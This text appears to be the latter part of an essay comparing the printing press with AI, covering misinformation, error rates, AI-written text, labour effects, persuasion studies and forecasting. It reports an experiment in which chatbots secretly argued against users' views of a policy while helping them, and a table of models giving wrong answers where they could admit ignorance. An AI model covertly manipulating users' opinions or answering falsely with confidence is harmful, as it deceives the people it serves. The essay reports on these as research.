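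*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection. It accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first, but argues that this doesn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. That is correct, because we can infer very little from the speed of adoption about what a technology will be able to do by the time people adopt it. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

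### Harari's witches

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the history of print to argue against the idea that more information brings more truth. *AI futures* (2026) quotes his description of the witch-hunts as "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information", which printing made easier. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats Harari's point that Copernicus's work on the motion of the planets sold far fewer copies than the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual.

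Harari gave his reasons in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels. To write truthfully about the Roman Empire, someone has to spend years learning Latin and Greek and then work out whether an inscription by Augustus is propaganda. A person making up a story about Rome can start at once, keep it simple and leave out anything unpleasant. In an open contest, he said, the version that is easier to produce and more pleasing wins unless people pay for universities, courts and newspapers to find out the truth. Condorcet had expected truth to win with little help.

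Harari makes more of the witch-hunts than the evidence supports. Sociologists who tested the influence of the *Malleus* found only a modest link with the trials. The sales comparison is also weak, because Copernicus wrote for people who could follow a great deal of geometry, and such a book was bound to sell fewer copies than a handbook for judges. Within about 150 years, most astronomers agreed with him.

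But that outcome supports Harari's main argument. A book with few readers prevailed because those readers checked each other's observations. Cheap copies did not automatically lead to either the checking or the trials, so both were indirect effects of print.

### Machines that compose

Harari doesn't think print is a good guide to AI. He told Gardels that with a press "you decide what to print", whereas AI will start to make such decisions itself. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can choose between cutting salad and committing murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

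In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift joked about a machine that writes. A professor shows Gulliver the Engine, a frame of wood and wire that assistants crank to produce random words, while others copy down anything that makes sense. With it, the most ignorant person could write books on philosophy or law "without the least assistance from genius or study". Open Culture's *300 Years Before ChatGPT, Jonathan Swift’s Gulliver’s Travels Imagined Machines Writing Books* (2026) points out that his target was the Royal Society. Because the passage is satire, this report does not judge it as a prediction, but it shows that someone in the age of the hand press could imagine a machine that composed text instead of copying it.

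Mark Twain came closer to the present worry about AI. He lost a fortune on a typesetting machine, and in a late story set in an Austrian printing shop in 1490, a mysterious boy conjures up copies of the striking printers to do their work. Jeff Jarvis (2026), in *Mark Twain warned us about AI over a century ago*, reads these "Duplicates", who turn out text endlessly, as a warning about AI. He had earlier argued in *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) that the age of print was an interlude between two more conversational ages. If he is right, the habits that print encouraged, such as treating a text as finished and its author as an authority, may be a poor guide to what comes next.

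A chatbot can write for a single reader, as a scribe could, but at a price closer to that of print. Many of print's effects came from large numbers of people reading the same words, as with Luther's pamphlets and the astronomical tables that Tycho Brahe compared, and those effects may not carry over to chatbots.

Ownership also differs, because hundreds of printers competed in Europe, while only a few companies run the most capable AI models. A government could control these companies far more easily than any pope could control the printers. But other companies publish models that are only some months behind the leading ones, and anyone can download them. Since a downloaded model can't be recalled, government control may work well for the newest systems but poorly for those released a year earlier.

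The biggest difference between print and AI is that AI keeps improving. A printer from 1500 would have recognised the wooden hand press of 1780 and could soon have worked it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The task length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models had since reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

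For comparison, the price of a book took about 29 years to halve at Dittmar and Seabold's average rate. Task length and price are different quantities, and METR's tasks are mostly software jobs, many with answers that a tester can check. Even so, what a visitor to a printing shop in 1470 learned about what a press could do stayed useful for centuries, while tests of an AI model from early 2025 were out of date by the end of 2026.

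### Errors that don't match

Perotti feared that one careless editor would put the same mistakes into hundreds of copies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a related problem. It asks models factual questions and counts how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. These are the results from autumn 2026.

| Model | Company | Share of missed questions with a wrong answer |
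|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50 percent gives 15 wrong answers and declines to answer 15 questions. A model that answers more questions correctly could have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers.

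The wide range suggests that wrong answers depend partly on how companies choose to build their models. Erasmus similarly blamed errors in books on printers who would not pay a corrector.

Perotti's fear partly fits AI, since one faulty model can mislead millions of people. Chatbot errors are harder to list than the ones Aldus found in the Lyon forgeries, because a chatbot has no fixed text to correct. Two people who ask it the same question may get different answers, one right and one wrong. But a company can replace a faulty model for all its users in a day, which no printer could do with books he had already sold.

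Producing text this way directly causes the errors. The harm they do depends on whether schools, courts and newspapers check the answers before relying on them.

### Too much to check

People now complain about the amount of text written by AI, much as earlier readers complained about too many books. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detection program on 65,000 online articles published between 2020 and May 2025. It found that the share written mostly by AI rose to about half by late 2024 and then levelled off. In a separate check, only about 14 percent of the articles in Google's search results were AI-written. These figures are rough because detection programs make mistakes, especially with text that a person has edited, but they suggest that a lot of AI writing reaches few readers.

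In a 2025 study of 15 million biomedical abstracts, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. They compared the frequency of these words with the earlier trend rather than using detection programs. They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because much AI-assisted text contains none of these words, and it doesn't measure the papers' quality.

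Reading is only part of the difficulty for scientists. In September 2026 Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, published *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Almost half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that when AI speeds up one stage of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

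The numbers are the scientists' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them. Two of the three organisations also belong to a company that sells AI. This makes the finding about backlogs more believable, since it does little to promote AI.

AI can do some of the work that indexes and book reviews did for earlier readers, because it can summarise a pile of papers in minutes, but it can't always do the experiment that shows which paper is right. AI directly increases the amount of text. Whether it speeds up science depends on whether universities and their funders pay for more testing, and they don't have to do so just because writing has become easier.

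### The scribes' complaint again

The scribes of Genoa petitioned against cheap printed books in 1472, about twenty-two years after printing began. Economists found signs of a similar threat to young workers' jobs less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. An early version a year before, based on a large payroll company's records, had put the relative decline at 13 percent. The 2026 paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they were not describing a general collapse in jobs.

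The French central bank, the Banque de France, found a similar pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the bank found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. Employers may be keeping the staff they have and taking on fewer beginners.

Neither result proves that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same kind of job removes some of these influences, but a company short of money often cuts junior hiring first anyway.

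So far, AI's effect on workers resembles printing's effect on scribes in that experienced workers have done better than beginners. But a scribe in 1475 had time to become skilled enough to work on prayer books for dukes, and printing presses could never paint initials. If METR's trend continues, the tasks that are safe for experienced workers will keep changing.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes of labour that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." This is too vague to judge as a forecast.

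AI directly reduces demand for routine writing and coding. Whether young people lose out permanently depends on employers, who could train beginners for different work, and on governments, which could pay for the training.

### One conversation or eight weeks

Erasmus and Berkeley blamed printing for disorder, but neither could measure how much a pamphlet changed readers' minds. Researchers can now measure how much AI changes people's minds by randomly assigning participants to talk to different persuaders.

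In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Donations are a more convincing measure than opinions, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

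A November 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggests the opposite, at least for hidden persuasion. They gave 3,160 people access to chatbots, some of which secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had shifted opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

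The two studies are compatible, because AI can be very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss a subject with it and much less so when it inserts remarks while helping with something else. In the hidden version, some users may have seen only a few arguments in eight weeks. Many people also lack firm views on economic policy, so the 21 points may not apply to religion or party loyalty.

Luther's pamphlets worked partly because preachers and neighbours discussed them afterwards. A chatbot can both make an argument and discuss it, answering each person's own objections. Its power to persuade is a direct effect, but how much it changes politics depends on who gets people to talk to it and on whether companies and election laws allow such conversations.

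In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result makes that forecast look less likely to hold, but it doesn't settle the question, because most donors would deny that giving to charity is against their interests, even though it costs them money.

### What forecasters expect now

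Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other world events, because they think such teams already achieve most of the possible accuracy. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savannah, with no pressure to forecast as accurately as possible, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that forecasters can use AI too. They set no date for their prediction, so it can be disproved but never fully confirmed.

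They also think the technology is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting AI's development up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that most of those about society were wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. They add that few people predicted chatbots would appear to feed some users' delusions, while many expected AI to manipulate elections soon, which it had not obviously done by September 2025.

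Forecasting panels have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records on other subjects when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts typically answered 2030 and the forecasters 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten before the forecasters'.

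The same institute now regularly surveys more than three hundred experts. In the first results, from November 2025, the typical expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The experts also gave a 32 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have had at least as much impact as a "technology of the millennium", with the printing press as one of the examples.

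The forecast about working hours does well by the standards applied to Dewar, because it gives a number and a date, and a survey could settle it. But it predicts use, which was always the easier part to foresee in the history of print. The other forecast will be much harder to score, given that historians still disagree, after more than five hundred years, about how much impact the printing press had.
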